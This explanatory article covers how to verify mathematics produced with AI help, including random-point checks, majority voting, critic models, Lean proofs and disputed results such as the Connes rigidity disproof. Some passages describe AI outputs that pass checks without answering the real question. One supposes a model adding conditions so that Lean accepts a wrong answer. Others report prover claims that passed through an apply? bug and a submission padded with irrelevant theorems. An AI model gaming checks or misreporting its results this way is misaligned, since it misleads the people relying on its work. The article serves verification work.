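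A famous result from July 2026 is a good candidate for this test. The Jacobian conjecture stated that a polynomial map is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with AI, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

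- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* gives the map's Jacobian determinant as −2 everywhere. If that were false, the determinant plus 2 would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 14, so a check at one random point, with a million possible values per coordinate, would miss the error at most 14 times in a million. A CAS can also prove the claim by expanding the determinant in full. Whole-number arithmetic is enough to show that the map is not reversible, because (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all go to (0, 2, 0). Monash Lens reports that the short formula made the result easy for other mathematicians to verify.

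The bound requires exact arithmetic. Two polynomials of degree 10 that differ by 1 can have values near 10⁶⁰ when *x* is near a million. Floating-point numbers keep about 16 digits, so a program using them would compute a difference of zero.

It also requires a polynomial identity. The function sin(π*x*) is zero at every whole number, so testing only whole numbers would never show that it is nonzero elsewhere. Similarly, |*a*| − *a* is zero for every positive *a*, which is why positive test values could not expose the error in the integral. An identity between fractions of polynomials becomes a polynomial identity when both sides are multiplied by the denominators.

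### A second method and a second system

Complex analysis gives another way to calculate the integral. The function 1/((*x*² + *a*²)(*x*² + *b*²)) becomes infinite at four points, ±*ia* and ±*ib*. With the residue theorem, the integral over the whole real line can be calculated from the two points above the real axis. For *a* = −2, one of these is −*ia* = 2*i*, so anyone who uses this method has to consider the sign of *a*. The two contributions give π/(|*ab*|(|*a*| + |*b*|)) for the whole line, and half of that is the correct answer.

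The second method was useful here because the model had to make a choice that it had been able to skip in the first. Another derivation with partial fractions might have repeated the mistake. If the model had misread the lower limit as 1, both methods would have given the same wrong answer, even with no errors in the working.

A second CAS will also confirm the faulty formula if the user copies the declaration positive=True into it. Entering the problem again from its original wording is safer. Even then, two systems can share a fault, as when Maple and Mathematica both returned 0 for a positive integral.

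### Asking the model again

An easier way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. More attempts make the answer the model tends to give most often more likely to win, so this works only if that answer is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%, independently on each attempt. A majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. If the model instead gives the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 60%, the majority is right only 32% of the time with five attempts and 15% with 25.

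The attempts come from the same model and usually the same prompt, so they can share a misreading or a gap in knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, so no vote could have found the right count. In the integral above, a model that habitually treats parameters as positive could give the same faulty formula a hundred times. Disagreement between attempts is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence if the attempts used different methods, differently worded prompts or different models, though Schmitt and colleagues found that different models sometimes take the same false shortcut.

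Self-checking also has a poor record. Kang and colleagues found that models that keep working after a first answer nearly always repeat it. A more specific task is to find the first faulty step in a written solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. The reasoning model o1-mini did better than GPT-4o. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from frontier models' solutions to recent open-ended problems, which took more than 500 hours of human work. They tested 29 critics and found that, with a few exceptions, open models were worse than closed ones at finding faulty steps.

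A critic's objection is often much easier to check than the whole solution. If a critic says that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and explains why, a mathematician can check that in minutes. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and all of those mistakes were real. One of the five was his own paper, where the proof described certain kernels incorrectly, although the theorem still seemed to hold.

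These results cover only the papers that the AI flagged. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the others, so a report that finds no mistakes is much weaker evidence than a confirmed objection.

### What Lean guarantees

The strictest check is a formal proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition: a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Mathematicians rarely write proofs in such detail, but proof assistants such as Lean make it practical. The user or a model writes the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks every step.

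If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but Lean can't check whether that statement matches the intended problem. The model's formula for the integral can't be proved for all nonzero *a* and *b*, because it is false at *a* = −2 and *b* = 3. But a model could add the conditions *a* > 0 and *b* > 0, which make the formula true. Lean would then accept a correct proof, even though the formula is still the wrong answer to the original problem.

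Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Lean's functions return a value for every input, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. Lean's main library, mathlib, also assigns 0 to an integral that doesn't converge. At *a* = 0, the integral in the example is infinite, so it equals 0 in Lean. The correct formula divides by zero there, so it also gives 0. The theorem is therefore true in Lean even without the condition that *a* and *b* are nonzero. A reader who doesn't know these conventions might conclude that the integral really is 0 when *a* = 0.

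Someone who receives a Lean proof has to check more than whether it compiles. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an outside review of a large proof would involve compiling it in a clean environment, examining its imports and axioms, and confirming that the formal statement is the intended one. The axioms are easy to list. On Reservoir, Lean's package index, an entry for a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture includes a command that prints them. The entry shows only three axioms, all standard in Lean, and links to a separate verification. If the author had assumed the conclusion as an extra axiom, it would appear in this list.

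A bug in the surrounding software can mislead people too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this bug in at least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They recommend using patched versions of Lean and checking which axioms a proof uses. A newer tool, comparator, accepts only a conservative set of axioms, but it does not address the `apply?` bug.

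A valid theorem may also be irrelevant to the main result. *ProofVMM* (2026) examines a submission with 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel had accepted, but none was part of the chain leading to the main target, which remained unproved.

### When the formal statement doesn't match

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such problems in five collections of Lean exercises and their later versions, about 10,000 statements in all. Their programs produced 4,833 findings, including about 400 with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. The total is not an error rate, because it includes unconfirmed warnings and can count the same problem in several versions.

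In CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, one exercise about repeating sequences required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of the sequence. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every sequence trivially repeats after 0 steps, so the conditions contradicted each other. Anything can be proved from contradictory conditions, so a model could "solve" the exercise without any combinatorics. The original version of another exercise included an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version included only the inequality.

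Some differences between an exercise and its Lean version are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. They call this condition essential, but the Lean version is still true, and more general than the original. Mathlib includes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions.

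A formal proof can also differ from a written proof of the same theorem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. The Lean proof confirmed the theorem but gave no support to the written argument.

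Bastounis and colleagues found a similar difference in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one lemma, the written proof bounds *m* derivatives of a solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 and uses a different infinite series. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about this lemma, it found the discrepancy within four minutes. The Lean estimate is weaker, so it can't confirm the one in the paper. The final Lean theorem is unaffected because its proof uses the weaker estimates, and the researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

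They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Like Richardson's theorem, this result rules out a method that works in every case, but an expert can still compare one formal statement with one problem.

A formal statement can match the official wording of a problem and still not answer the question that most mathematicians care about. The choice of problem was controversial for the Navier–Stokes result, in which OpenAI proved that a solution can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes this version as less interesting and probably much easier than the one without a force. The proof nevertheless seems eligible for the million-dollar prize through a disputed loophole, according to Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

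Comparing a formal statement with the original problem takes expert time, and there is now a backlog. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October had complete Lean proofs. When they wrote, a few days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

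OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) includes a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture concerns infinite groups with infinite conjugacy classes and a rigidity condition called property (T). Every group has an associated algebra, its group von Neumann algebra, and according to the conjecture, this algebra determines the group for groups of this kind. Disproving it requires two different groups of this kind with the same algebra.

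Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's construction works. Each group combines a commutative group with another group that acts on it. A Fourier transform turns the algebra of the commutative part into functions on a space. This loses some information about how the elements of that part multiply, so two different commutative parts can lead to the same algebra. The two groups in OpenAI's basic pair must be different because one has elements of order four, which return to the identity after four repetitions and no sooner, and the other has none.

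OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten results and took responsibility for their correctness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the code contained no uses of "sorry", the Lean keyword that marks a step without a proof.

In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted the abstract of a paper that calls this disproof invalid. According to the abstract, the critic traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code, found "two independent paths to failure", and formalized both in Lean, also without errors or any use of "sorry". The critic concludes that the conjecture remains open.

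Both sides report Lean code that compiles, so compilation can't settle the dispute. If both use only Lean's standard axioms and those axioms are consistent, they can't have proved contradictory formal statements. Either the two sets of theorems are compatible, or at least one formal statement doesn't mean what its author says it means. A reviewer would have to compare the definitions in OpenAI's final theorem with the usual ones for the groups and their algebras. The reviewer would then have to check whether the critic's theorems contradict that final theorem or only an interpretation of the construction behind it.

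There is other evidence that the conjecture is false. Zhou found a separate counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's counterexample keeps the commutative part the same and changes how the other group acts on it. Both constructions use the idea of the Fourier transform, and Zhou checked only selected parts in Lean, so Zhou's work does not fully confirm OpenAI's proof. But the objection in the abstract concerns OpenAI's construction, so even if it is correct, the conjecture remains open only if Zhou's proof also fails. In *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the reference work MathWorld, Weisstein treats OpenAI's result as a disproof.
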